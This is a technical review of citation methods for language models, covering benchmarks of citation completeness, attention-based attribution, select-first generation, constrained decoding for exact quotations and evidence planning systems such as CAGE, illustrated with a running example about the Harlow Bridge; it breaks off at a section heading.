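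Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the researchers know in advance which ones a reader needs. This removes the need for a support checker, whose accuracy can drop to about 50% in complex cases. The score is the share of needed documents that the model cites. If a question needs n documents, only the first n + 1 citations count, so a model gains nothing by citing everything.

The four question sets vary the reasoning that connects the answer to its evidence. In RepliQA, one passage states the answer word for word. In BoolQ-M, one passage settles a yes/no question without containing the word "yes" or "no". MuSiQue questions need a chain of two to four passages. NeoQA uses invented news articles. Some of its questions need a chain of two articles, and others ask for the time between two events. The researchers tested 18 models, including these:

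| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

When one passage is enough, all but the smallest models cite it almost every time. On MuSiQue, every model leaves out some evidence, and larger models do not always do better. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored below the one with 8 billion. Qwen3-32B cited only 62.5% of the needed MuSiQue passages when its wrong answers were counted along with its right ones, so wrong answers accounted for part of its apparent weakness in citing.

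The score of 87.0 is an average over passages, so it does not show how many answers had all the passages they needed. From the paper's counts, about 30% of GPT-5.2's correct MuSiQue answers lacked at least one needed passage. For Llama-3.3-70B the figure was almost 90%. Banerjee and colleagues saw the same pattern on questions about real news. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a correct answer with complete evidence only 28% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 8% of the time, although about 82% of its answers were correct.

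#### Why the middle of the chain goes uncited

Suppose a user asks, "When did the bridge with a 412-metre main span open to cars?" Passage B, read with its page title, shows that the bridge is the Harlow Bridge, and passage A gives the year it opened. A typical answer, "1934 [A]", is correct, but a reader who follows the marker cannot confirm that the Harlow Bridge has a 412-metre main span.

When the model reaches the marker, it has just written "1934", which appears in passage A, while passage B has no words in common with the answer. MuSiQue shows a similar pattern overall. The last passage in a chain contains 97% of the answer's words on average, and the earlier passages contain between 7% and 12%. Models cited the last passage most often and the earlier ones much less. GPT-5.2's incomplete answers had one citation too few on average, and 89% of the citations they included were correct.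 The model mostly stopped citing too soon, even though the prompt asked for all paragraphs needed to verify the answer.

The lack of shared words can't be the whole explanation, because models also cite the right passage for an answer of "yes". In NeoQA's time-span questions, neither of the two articles contains the answer, such as "28 days", yet most models cited the two articles more completely than they did for chains of two. Buchmann and Gurevych conclude that models cite a passage containing the exact answer at the expense of the others. The two kinds of question also differ in other ways, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

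Memory from training is a less likely cause, because models on MuSiQue cited more completely when they could answer the question without any documents. If knowing the answer led them to neglect the passages, their citations would probably have been less complete on those questions.

The benchmark's very short answer format probably made the problem worse. A longer answer, such as "The bridge with the 412-metre span is the Harlow Bridge [B], which opened to cars in 1934 [A]", would have room for a separate citation for the intermediate fact.

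#### Using attention to find the missing passages

A model's attention values record how strongly each token of the answer drew on each token of the passages. Buchmann and Gurevych used them to look for evidence that the markers had missed. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads. For head d, the score of a passage s for an answer r is

M_d(r, s) = (1 / |r|) Σᵢ Σⱼ attention_d(i, j)

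where i runs over the |r| tokens of the answer and j over the tokens of the passage. A weighted average over the heads then gives the passage's attention score. The simplest version weights all heads equally. Better versions use only heads that picked out relevant passages in training examples, or learn the weights by removing passages and recording how the probability of the answer changes.

The researchers then combined these scores with the probability that the model had given to each marker, and with the scores of two search methods that compared each passage with the question and the answer. On MuSiQue the combinations cited these shares of the needed passages:

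| Model | Markers alone | With attention | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

The gains are large, but ordinary search scores contribute at least as much to them as attention does. Attention is best at finding the passage that contains the answer. Search also uses the question, whose words often appear in the earlier passages, as "412 metres" does in passage B.

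The table also makes the combined methods look better than they would in practice. They always returned one passage more than the number needed. The researchers had that number, but a working system would not. The models' own markers were generated without it, and their main fault was that there were too few of them.

The other tests avoid this advantage by using the two highest-scoring paragraphs for every statement. On questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports, a checker found that an average of 44.9% of Llama-3.3-70B's statements were supported with the model's own markers, compared with 80.3% with all methods combined. Attention alone did slightly better, at 81.2%. Longer answers provide more tokens for tracing the sources.

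The method needs access to a model's internal values, so outside developers cannot apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.2. It also changes only the citations. If the model has wrongly written that the bridge opened to cars in 1931, better markers will lead the reader to the right passage but will not correct the year.

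## Selecting the evidence before writing each sentence

A model writes an inline citation after the sentence it supports, so the citation can't affect that sentence. In select-first generation, the system chooses short spans of source text and decides which of them each sentence will use before the model writes. The spans chosen for a sentence become its citation. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) developed the method for answering questions and summarizing several news articles at once.

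### The algorithm

The system starts with a set of documents D and, for question answering, a question q.

1. The model copies relevant spans h₁ … h_m word for word from D.
2. Software looks for each span in the documents and drops any it cannot find.
3. The model groups the remaining spans into ordered clusters C₁ … C_n, one for each sentence of the answer.
4. The model writes the sentences one at a time. Given the sentences so far and the next cluster, it aims for the sentence s_{i+1} that maximizes p(s_{i+1} | s₁ … s_i, C_{i+1}).
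5. Software attaches C_{i+1} to that sentence as its citation.

Suppose a user asks when the Harlow Bridge opened and how long its main span is. From passages A and B the model might copy four spans:

- h₁: "The Harlow Bridge opened to rail traffic in 1931"
- h₂: "to cars in 1934"
- h₃: "main span is 412 metres"
- h₄: "a combined road and rail bridge"

The words of h₄ are in neither passage, so the software drops it. The model then plans two sentences, with C₁ = {h₁, h₂} and C₂ = {h₃}. It uses C₁ to write, "The Harlow Bridge opened to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1934." It then uses that sentence and C₂ to write, "Its main span is 412 metres." The first sentence cites two spans of passage A, and the second cites one span of passage B.

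This procedure guarantees more than a numbered list of passages does. Every sentence has at least one citation, and every citation leads to a real document that contains the cited words. The reader can also check a few words instead of a page.

The plan could also help with questions that need a chain of facts, where models tend to cite only the last passage. For "When did the bridge with a 412-metre main span open to cars?", a sentence written from a cluster containing h₂ and h₃ would cite both passages, even though only passage A contains "1934". But the model can still omit h₃ earlier, when it selects the evidence.

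### What it costs

An answer of n sentences takes n + 2 model calls: one to select, one to plan, and one for each sentence. The two-sentence bridge answer takes four. Slobodkin and colleagues also tested a looser version with two calls. The first selects the spans. In the second, the model names the spans it will combine, drafts a sentence from them, repeats this until it has used them all, and then writes the final text.

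They measured the average cost of each step with Google's Gemini Pro, in the version of December 2023. ALCE in this table means the inline-citation prompt of Gao and colleagues, run on the same model:

| Step | Questions: input tokens | Questions: seconds | Summaries: input tokens | Summaries: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting spans | 10,727 | 6.3 | 6,879 | 33.1 |
| Planning | 2,536 | 4.7 | 6,425 | 5.2 |
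| Writing sentence by sentence | 3,734 | 6.8 | 17,003 | 5.6 |
| Strict version, total | 16,997 | 17.8 | 30,307 | 43.9 |
| Planning and writing in one call | 2,962 | 3.3 | 10,273 | 17.1 |
| Two-call version, total | 13,689 | 9.6 | 17,152 | 50.2 |
| ALCE | 8,476 | 6.7 | 7,341 | 9.2 |

For questions, the strict version read twice as many tokens as ALCE and took almost three times as long. For summaries, it read four times as many and took almost five times as long. Most of the extra time for summaries went into selection, where the model had to copy out an average of 551 tokens. The exact times are out of date, but the extra calls and the copying are part of the design.

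### Where the constraint leaks

Buchmann and Gurevych describe select-first methods as "enforcing a strict mapping between evidence and response". The mapping is strict in that each sentence has a fixed set of evidence spans, but it does not ensure that the sentence agrees with them.

The formula in step 4 makes the constraint look tighter than it is. The model does not receive the cluster alone. It receives the documents with a mark before and after each span in the cluster, and the system cuts each document off after its last marked span. A fuller version of the formula would be

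p(s_{i+1} | s₁ … s_i, C_{i+1}, D′, q; θ)

where D′ is the visible part of the documents and θ stands for the model's parameters. Information can enter a sentence through any of these terms, whether or not the cluster contains it.

The prompt includes the surrounding text D′ because the span "to cars in 1934" means little alone. But D′ also gives the model the unmarked text just before the span, "rail traffic in 1931". The prompt tells the model to cover "all and only" the marked spans, but nothing enforces this. The model may also add the name of the river under the bridge, drawing on its parameters θ.

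The model can also take details from the earlier sentences s₁ … s_i, so a new sentence can depend on facts that its own cluster does not contain. Including the earlier sentences is still useful for cohesion. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences written with and without them, and about 30% were more cohesive with them, mostly because the model made better use of words such as "it" and "they". Without them, an answer about the Ohio River gave the river's length in one sentence and then introduced the river and its length again in the next.

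The method never checks the finished sentence against the cluster. If the model writes, "The Harlow Bridge opened to trains in 1934 and to cars in 1931," the software still attaches h₁ and h₂. The spans make the correct sentence much more probable, and a low sampling temperature keeps the model close to its most probable wording, but the most probable sentence can still be false.

The two-call version ties each sentence to its evidence even more loosely. The model sees all the selected spans at once while it writes, so it can use evidence from one sentence's cluster in another sentence. It then revises its drafts into a final text, and the software gives each final sentence the spans planned for its draft. A detail that moves between sentences during the revision ends up with the wrong citation.

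Even exactly copied spans can mislead. The fragments "The Harlow Bridge opened" and "in 1931" are both in passage A and would pass the string match, but together they leave out "to rail traffic". If the user asked about cars, a model writing from these fragments may well produce the original false sentence, backed by two exact quotations. The model may also have reached an answer before selecting any spans, then chosen spans to fit it.

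### What people found when they checked

Slobodkin and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the two-call version, which had the best balance of text quality and citation quality in automatic tests. Their judgments therefore do not show how well the strict version performs. The test sets contained 45 questions and 65 groups of news articles.

| | Questions: ALCE | Questions: select-first | Summaries: ALCE | Summaries: select-first |
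|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, human judges | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Time to check | 59 s | 35 s | 47 s | 22 s |
| Fluency (out of 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.5 | not rated | not rated |
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Sentences without a citation | 26.9% | 0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Supported, automatic checker | 49.8% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 72.8% |

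The clearest gain is in checking time, which fell by 41% for questions and 53% for summaries. The cited text shrank by much more. It was about 45 times shorter for questions and about 11 times shorter for summaries, yet summaries had the larger percentage saving in time. The reduction in length is a poor guide to the time saved, presumably because people don't read a whole document to check one sentence.

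Whether the time saved on checking is worth the longer wait depends on how often readers check the citations. For questions, the two-call version took about 3 seconds longer than ALCE to produce an answer and saved 24 seconds of checking. For summaries, it took 41 seconds longer and saved 25.

The support scores are less clear. Answers to questions were rarely longer than three sentences, so a gap of 6.8 points across 45 answers amounts to ten sentences at most. The judges also often disagreed. Three people judged each of 101 sampled sentences, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

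The summarization scores depend on how much text each citation covers as well as on how accurate the sentences are. ALCE cites a whole article, so a detail found anywhere in it counts as supported, while a select-first citation has to contain the detail within about 75 tokens. ALCE's higher score therefore does not show that its sentences were more faithful to the articles.

Slobodkin and colleagues looked at 109 sentences that the judges had marked as unsupported. About 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the selected span or a neighbouring one. One summary, for example, named Obama where the cited text said only "the president". The researchers conclude that such gaps do little to hinder checking, because a reader can look at the nearby text. That is reasonable for the partly supported sentences, but the researchers offer no similar explanation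 for the other 58%.

### Why the checker scored ALCE so low

ALCE scored 49.8% for question answering when the automatic checker rated its answers, and 87.6% when people rated the same kind of answers. On the automatic scores alone, select-first generation would lead by almost 40 points instead of 7.

Sentences without citations probably explain part of the difference. The automatic score averages all sentences, and 26.9% of ALCE's sentences had no citation. If each of those counted as a failure, the highest possible score would be 73.1%. The human score is well above that, so the judges apparently rated only sentences with citations. Among those, the checker would have accepted about 68% (49.8 / 73.1).

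That leaves a gap of about 20 points, and citation length is a likely cause. The checker had to find support for one sentence in more than 2,000 tokens of text. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) later used the same checker on answers paired with all their source documents, averaging more than 4,600 words excluding common words such as "the". The checker found support for 71.0% of the facts, while human judges found it for 90.9%. The gap is again about 20 points, though the human figure comes from only 20 examples.

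The results for summaries fit this explanation: ALCE's citations were less than half as long, only 3.4% of sentences had no citation, and the automatic and human scores were almost equal.

If the judges did skip uncited sentences, their scores understate one advantage of selecting first, because the human support score would not show how completely the answers were cited. For questions, roughly 64% of all ALCE sentences would have been both cited and supported (87.6% of 73.1%), compared with 94.4% for the select-first answers.

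### Short citations and missing context

Text spans can lose context, as passages cut from a page can. For example, the citation "main span is 412 metres" does not name the bridge.

Hirsch and colleagues measured how common this problem is. They reran the two-call version and had GPT-4o split each output sentence into single facts, an average of 2.6 per sentence. They then rewrote each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". For summaries, according to the checker, the cited spans supported 80.3% of the facts as originally worded but only 58.0% of the rewritten facts. For questions, the share fell from 88.0% to 83.9%.

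Human judges were stricter about the rewritten facts. They found that the cited spans supported 54.3% of these facts in summaries and 53.6% in answers, while the full source documents supported 91.5% and 90.9%. Most of the facts were in the sources, but the citations often left out text needed to confirm them. The researchers did the judging themselves, on 20 examples for each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

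Differences between the tests may explain why these figures seem inconsistent with the 94.4% that Slobodkin and colleagues reported for questions. The later test is stricter because each fact has to include the names and circumstances that the rest of the answer supplies. The judges in 2024 also saw the selected spans highlighted in the source documents, which may have helped them understand what each fragment referred to.

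A system can reduce the problem by citing the whole sentence around each span. This raised the automatic support score of the two-call version slightly, from 89.3% to 91.5% for questions and from 72.8% to 75.0% for summaries. The summary score rose much more, from 48.9% to 83.9%, for a small model that Slobodkin and colleagues had trained to select and plan in one step, with constrained decoding to keep its copying exact. Some of that increase may have occurred because the checker had trouble with ungrammatical fragments.

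Citing whole sentences instead of exact spans adds little reading compared with citing whole documents. Hirsch and colleagues used news summaries in which people had marked the supporting text by hand. The support for one summary sentence averaged 231 characters as spans, 485 as full source sentences, and 7,227 as whole documents. Full sentences are about twice as long as spans, but about one-fifteenth as long as documents. A cited sentence would still omit a name that appears only in the sentence before it.

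Highlighting the span in its original document avoids having to choose one length. The reader can start with the highlighted words and read the surrounding text when something is unclear. The system needs to store only the file and the position of each span. Hirsch and colleagues found that this added about 700 bytes per output. This may be the best arrangement for a reader, but automatic checkers and other programs usually receive only the extracted words.

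### Listing the evidence and answering in one pass

Repeated calls take a lot of compute for long documents, and a simpler design uses one prompt to get both the evidence and the answer. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) gave models a question about a long text, such as a story, a court judgment or a set of research papers. They instructed the model to copy up to ten relevant passages of any length into a numbered list, then write an essay that cites the list. If the text was too long for the model, the system summarized it in parts and combined the summaries.

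This approach selects evidence before writing, as select-first generation does, but drops much of that method's structure. No plan assigns evidence to sentences, so the model chooses each citation marker as it writes, as in inline citation. The original algorithm also deletes any span that software cannot find in the sources, while this approach keeps the passages in the list even if they are wrong.

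Wright and colleagues found that models were poor at copying. This table shows the percentage of evidence sentences that matched the source exactly, before and after training on examples of the task:

| Model | Before training | After training | After training on shuffled documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.6 | 52.8 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 78.4 | 54.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5.5 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
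| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.8 | 33.8 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | not trained | not trained |

Evidence fails an exact-match test if even one comma has changed. A looser test checks whether at least half of the text appears in the source as one unbroken stretch. 96.3% of GPT-4o mini's evidence passed this test, so most of it was probably lightly altered rather than invented. But the looser test would also accept "to cars in 1931", which differs from the true text by one digit.

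Step 2 of the original algorithm would have deleted almost nine tenths of GPT-4o mini's evidence in these results if it required an exact string match, including many passages with only trivial changes. A system can instead search for the closest real text, as Hirsch and colleagues did in their tool, but then it needs a rule for how much difference to allow.

#### Training on invented books

Language models produced the training data, first generating invented titles for fiction and non-fiction books, then outlines, questions, answers and supporting passages. They then wrote the chapters, with instructions to include the passages word for word. Because the passages existed before the chapters, the researchers knew exactly where the evidence for each answer was. A final step removed answers that failed to address the question or that the text did not support, leaving 11,309 examples from 2,352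 documents.

Training improved the citations as well as the copying. On a set of synthetic news articles and conversations, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for agreement between sentences and their cited evidence from 38.0 to 57.5 out of 100, close to GPT-4o mini's 60.1. GPT-4o mini also did the scoring, and may have scored its own output too highly. The essays mostly improved too, though all three Llama models did worse on court judgments.

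#### Evidence from the middle of a document

Untrained models also took too little evidence from the middle of long texts, and GPT-4o mini took a large share from near the beginning. In three of the four test sets, the human-written reference summaries drew evenly on the whole text, so the location of the useful material does not fully explain the bias.

Bias in selecting evidence matters more when the model selects before writing, because the selected evidence limits what the answer can say. If a report gives a bridge's opening date on page 2 and its closure on page 40, a model that selects mainly from the early pages may describe the closed bridge as open, even if every quotation is accurate.

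Ordinary training did little to correct the bias. Wright and colleagues then trained the models on books with their chapters in random order, so that position would be a less useful guide to where the evidence was. The selected evidence became more evenly spread for some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but exact copying fell from 78.4% with ordinary training to 54.5%. A designer who used this method would get broader coverage but more copying errors.

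### Planning the claims along with their sources

Some later systems plan larger or more explicit units than a cluster of spans. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) describes a tool that answers questions about scientific papers. The tool extracts quotes from the retrieved passages, groups them by theme into the sections of a report, and writes one section at a time. The grouping determines which quotes belong to a section, but not which sentence each quote supports. The outline can also include a section with no quotes, which the model then writes entirely from its parameters. In the original algorithm, a cluster without spans would give the model nothing to write a sentence from.

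*CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the plan more explicit by deciding the claims in advance. A first model reads five retrieved documents and maps each claim the answer should make to the documents that support it. For the bridge, one entry in this map would link "The Harlow Bridge opened to cars in 1934" to passage A. A second model turns each entry into a sentence with the listed citations. If the map contains no claims, the system declines to answer.

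The researchers motivate this design by counting the possible citations. If an answer makes m claims and any non-empty set of n documents could support each one, there are

(2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ

ways to assign the citations. With five documents and three claims, that is 31³, or 29,791. Once the map exists, only one assignment remains. The count does not measure the risk of error, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and the first model still has to find the right assignment. What the map does is separate that task from the writing.

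An experiment suggests that separating evidence selection from writing itself helps. With a small writing model on the ASQA questions from the ALCE benchmark, the full system scored 69.9 on an average of correctness, abstention and citation quality. The score fell to 52.6 when the researchers kept the selected documents but removed the links between claims and them, so narrowing the set of documents was not the main source of the benefit.

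The map constrains the writer only through training. GPT-5.5 checked that the documents supported each claim in the training examples, but the finished system doesn't repeat this check. If the map wrongly links "The Harlow Bridge opened to cars in 1931" to passage A, the writer will probably repeat the error. The writer also produces the citation markers itself, so it can depart from the map.

#### Results with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

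Yan and colleagues used the same small map model with two commercial models as writers, neither of which needed extra training. These are the most recent models in any of the tests described here, though CAGE selects whole documents and not spans, so the results do not carry over directly to the 2024 method. On ASQA, the two models performed as follows with and without the map:

| | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with map | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with map |
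|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 38.0% | 7.2% | 40.9% | 5.8% |
| Answers with an unsupported fact | 62.7% | 15.5% | 83.5% | 18.9% |
| Citation F1 | 70.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 94.5 |
| Answer correctness | 66.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 65.3 |

GPT-5.5 split each answer into single facts, and a support checker compared each fact with all five retrieved documents together to find unsupported ones. A fact could therefore pass even if its sentence cited the wrong document. Citation F1, a separate measure of whether sentences cite the right documents, also rose by more than 20 points.

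On this evidence, stronger models still benefit from planning. On their own, both models added many details that the checker could not find in the documents. Some of those details were probably true and came from memory, which would help explain why correctness fell by about 5 points when the map restricted the answers. The correctness score also falls when a system declines a question it could have answered, so greater caution may account for part of the loss. The checker may also be biased toward the map-based answers if their wording stays closer to the documents.

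The trade-off was steeper on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields. With the map, GPT-5.5's citation F1 rose from 49.8 to 89.2, but its correctness fell from 46.7 to 32.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 37 points of citation F1 and lost 11 points of correctness. A shorter answer with reliable citations may be worth that loss to someone who has to verify every statement, such as a lawyer preparing a filing, but someone looking for a first overview might prefer the fuller answer.

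#### Errors that selection passes on

If the model selects too much evidence, the planning step can leave out the surplus, as Slobodkin and colleagues point out, but later steps may be unable to detect that needed evidence is missing. In CAGE, the first model failed to preserve the supporting evidence in an average of 15.42% of cases.

This adds a second limit to the one set by retrieval. If retrieval finds the needed passage for 80 of 100 questions and selection loses the evidence for 15.42% of those, the writing model has the evidence for only about 68. An inline-citing model would have all 80 passages available, though it might use or cite them badly. Selecting first is therefore a better choice when the selecting model is strong. Yan and colleagues found the same in their system, where replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter map model with a 9-billion-parameter one raised the overall score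 on one dataset from 33.1 to 44.4, while enlarging the writer from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised it by only another 4.3 points.

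## Forcing quotations to match the source

A quotation beside a claim lets a reader check the claim without opening the source, as long as the quoted words are in the source. Tests by Wright and colleagues found that models often copy badly. Software can make quotations exact by comparing each one with the source after the model has written it, or by restricting the model's choice of words so that a mismatch never occurs.

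### Comparing quotations with the source

The software checks quotations with a string search. If the model quotes passage A as "The Harlow Bridge opened to rail traffic in 1931", the software looks for that sequence of characters in the stored passage and keeps the quotation if it finds a match. Select-first generation uses the same kind of search to drop invented spans.

A designer has to decide which differences between a quotation and its source to ignore. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepted quotations that differed only in capital letters, minor symbols or formatting, as well as quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Allowing ellipses is riskier because the omitted words can change the meaning. "The Harlow Bridge opened … in 1931" would pass even if the missing words showed that the bridge did not open that year.

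When a quotation doesn't match the source, the system can delete it, have the model try again, or replace it with the closest matching text from the source. Deletion leaves the claim without evidence, and another attempt takes time and may fail too. Replacement always produces words from the source, but the model didn't choose them.

### Permitting only words from the source

Constrained decoding acts while the model writes. Before each token, software works out the set C(s) of tokens that may follow the text so far, s. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

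p′(t | s) = p(t | s) / Σ_u p(u | s)

Here t is a permitted token, and u runs over all the tokens in C(s).

The restriction should apply only inside quotations, because the model needs to write claims in its own words. GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind, switches the restriction on and off with a state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave it seven states. The model moves from one to the next by writing special markers:

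| State | What the model may write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Anything | |
| Within the claim | Anything | "The bridge opened to cars in 1934." |
| Claim ended | The marker that opens a title | |
| Within the title | The exact title of a supplied document | "Harlow Bridge" |
| Title ended | The marker that opens a quotation | |
| Within the quotation | Words that continue a stretch of a supplied document, or the closing marker | "to cars in 1934" |
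| Quotation ended | Anything, including a new claim | |

Suppose that passage A is the only document and that every word is one token. Inside the quotation, the permitted words narrow quickly:

| Quotation so far | Permitted next word |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | any word in passage A |
| "to" | "rail" or "cars" |
| "to cars" | "in" |
| "to cars in" | "1934" |

The model may also close the quotation after any of these words. Since "in" occurs twice in passage A, before 1931 and before 1934, the software has to track the whole quotation, not just its last word. Otherwise the model could write "to cars in 1931".

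### What the guarantee covers

*ChopChop* (2025) calls constrained decoding sound if every text it produces satisfies the rule. For quotations, this means each one appears as an unbroken stretch of words in at least one supplied document. The guarantee holds however weak the model is, but only if the software is correct. Menick and colleagues described their version as an unfinished prototype, and they still had to penalize mismatched quotations during training.

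The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of words to quote, and the restriction can distort that choice. Ideally, as *AdapTrack* (2025) puts it formally, any two permitted texts s and s′ would keep their relative probabilities:

P(s | rule) / P(s′ | rule) = P(s) / P(s′)

Restricting one token at a time does not achieve this. Suppose a system must quote whole sentences, and a user asks for the length of the Harlow Bridge's main span. The model is likely to produce a paraphrase, "The main span is 412 metres", so it gives "The" a probability of 0.9 as the opening word and "Its", which opens passage B, 0.1.

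Both words are permitted, because passage A begins with "The". After "The", the model would write "Harlow" with a probability of only 0.02, but no other word is permitted, so the software raises this to 1. Assume that the model would then copy the rest of passage A without error, and that after "Its" it would copy the rest of passage B with a probability of 0.9. Without the restriction, the probabilities of the two exact quotations are

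passage A: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
passage B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Passage B should therefore be five times as likely as passage A. But with the restriction, the system quotes passage A nine times out of ten, so a reader who asks about length usually gets an exact quotation about opening dates.

### Exact quotations beside false claims

GopherCite writes the claim before the quotation, so the probability of the two together is

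P(claim | question, documents) × P(quotation | claim, question, documents)

The restriction affects only the second factor, so a false claim about the cars can still come with an exact quotation about the trains.

In an example from Menick and colleagues, GopherCite was asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3" and answered Saturday 17 March 1977. The lines it quoted mention the pubs running dry but contain no date.

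To get quotations that support the claims, the researchers had raters mark whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. As in WebGPT, a reward model trained on such judgments then chose among many answers to each question, 16 or 64 in the best versions. Raters found that 80.0% of answers to short factual questions and 66.9% of answers to ELI5 questions were both plausible and supported.

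Without this training, exact quotations helped little. On the ELI5 questions, a version that had only seen a few examples and was restricted to exact quotations scored 20.7%. The same base model scored 42.1% when it wrote only the answer and software then attached the most similar run of sentences from a search result. The software also chose among eight answers by similarity, so the difference in scores may not come only from how the quotations were produced.

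A quotation can also support a claim that is false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Raters marked the claim as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. If no retrieved page says that Red Bull does *not* make wings grow, the model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. The claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher" has the same problem, since the evidence would be a list of every president's occupations.

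### Building sentences out of quotations

Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *SEMQA*, proposed putting quotations inside a claim rather than next to it, as GopherCite does. In their semi-extractive answers, names, dates and core facts are marked spans copied from the sources, and the model writes only the words that connect them. One of their examples shows the copied spans in brackets: The song "[I'll Be Home for Christmas]" was originally released by [Bing Crosby] in [1943]. They collected 4,009 human-written answers of this kind to 1,376 questions.

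Schuster and colleagues report that readers in their study found these answers much easier to verify than ordinary answers with citations. They argue that the reader only has to confirm that no span was taken out of context. But when the spans are short, this check can take most of the effort of verifying an answer. For example, every span in "The [Harlow Bridge] opened to [cars] in [1931]" appears in passage A, but the sentence is false.

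The format also allows scoring without a support checker. For each source, software compares the words marked in the answer with those marked in a human-written answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (marked words in the answer + marked words in the human answer)

The false sentence shares three of its four marked words with a correct one, so it scores 2 × 3 / 8, or 0.75. The score takes little computation and is easy to interpret, but it counts the wrong year as a small error.

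### Quoting first, then claiming

*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reversed GopherCite's order. Its system, ReClaim, alternates between quotations and claims, writing each quotation before the claim based on it so that the quotation can influence the claim.

ReClaim also quotes only whole sentences, which rules out misleading fragments such as "The Harlow Bridge opened". The system arranges all the sentences in the retrieved passages into a prefix tree, in which sentences share a path as long as their tokens match. Passages A and B would form two branches, one starting with "The" and the other with "Its". At each step the system follows the most probable permitted token until it reaches the end of a sentence. The model then either quotes another sentence or begins the claim.

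With the restriction, every quotation was exact. A version that worked from three examples without the restriction copied 72–78% of its quotations exactly, depending on the dataset. A support checker then judged whether the quotations supported the claims. For Llama-3-8B, it accepted these percentages of the claims:

| Version | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples, no restriction | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
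| One trained model, restricted | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Two trained models, restricted | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

The single trained model had perfect quotations but fewer supported claims than the version without the restriction. It had access to all the passages while writing each claim, so it could draw on text it had not quoted. In the two-model version, one model picks the quotations and the other writes the claims, with access only to the quotations and claims so far. Withholding the passages from the second model, and training it for that task, raised support by about 20 points or more.

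The same checker had filtered the training data, which may inflate the scores of both trained versions. The filtering does not explain the gap between their scores, since both versions trained on the filtered data.

A more extreme variant had an untrained model summarize each quotation separately. Support rose to 94.5% on ASQA, but correctness fell from 53.5 to 33.0. A claim that stays close to its quotation is easy to support but may not answer the question.

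Writing out the quotations also more than doubles the length of many answers, and the format works poorly for claims that combine several sources. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) addresses the second problem by having the model record where each sentence comes from in a form that separates direct quotation from reasoning.

### Returning a location instead of a quotation

A system can also avoid copying by the model altogether. The documentation for Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the following steps:

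1. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, unless the developer has already divided them into blocks.
2. The model writes its answer with citations in a standard internal format.
3. Software converts each citation into a location and returns the text found there.

If passage A were a plain text file, a citation to it would contain the document's number, the character positions 0 to 69, and the whole sentence. A citation to a PDF gives a range of pages instead of character positions. Developers don't pay for the cited text as output, because the model doesn't write it.

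Anthropic now promises "the exact passages that support each claim". The steps above can ensure that passages are exact, but none of them checks whether a passage supports the claim. In a May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic promised only that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Its coding guide also says that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the developer did not supply. A reader who followed a valid pointer from the false claim about cars would at least see the full source sentence, which includes 1934.

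The guarantee does not cover completeness. Anthropic advises developers who extract fields from a document, such as a name or a date, to check that each field has a value and a citation, because the system guarantees neither. Telling the model to return only structured data can result in few or no citations. Developers can supply background notes that the model reads but cannot cite, so an answer may contain information with no citable source. In its launch announcement, Anthropic offered citations for claims "derived from the source material", which excludes anything the model adds from memory.

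The older page also reported that the feature cites the most relevant quotations more often than prompting does, but gave no figures.

### FullCite: three strategies compared

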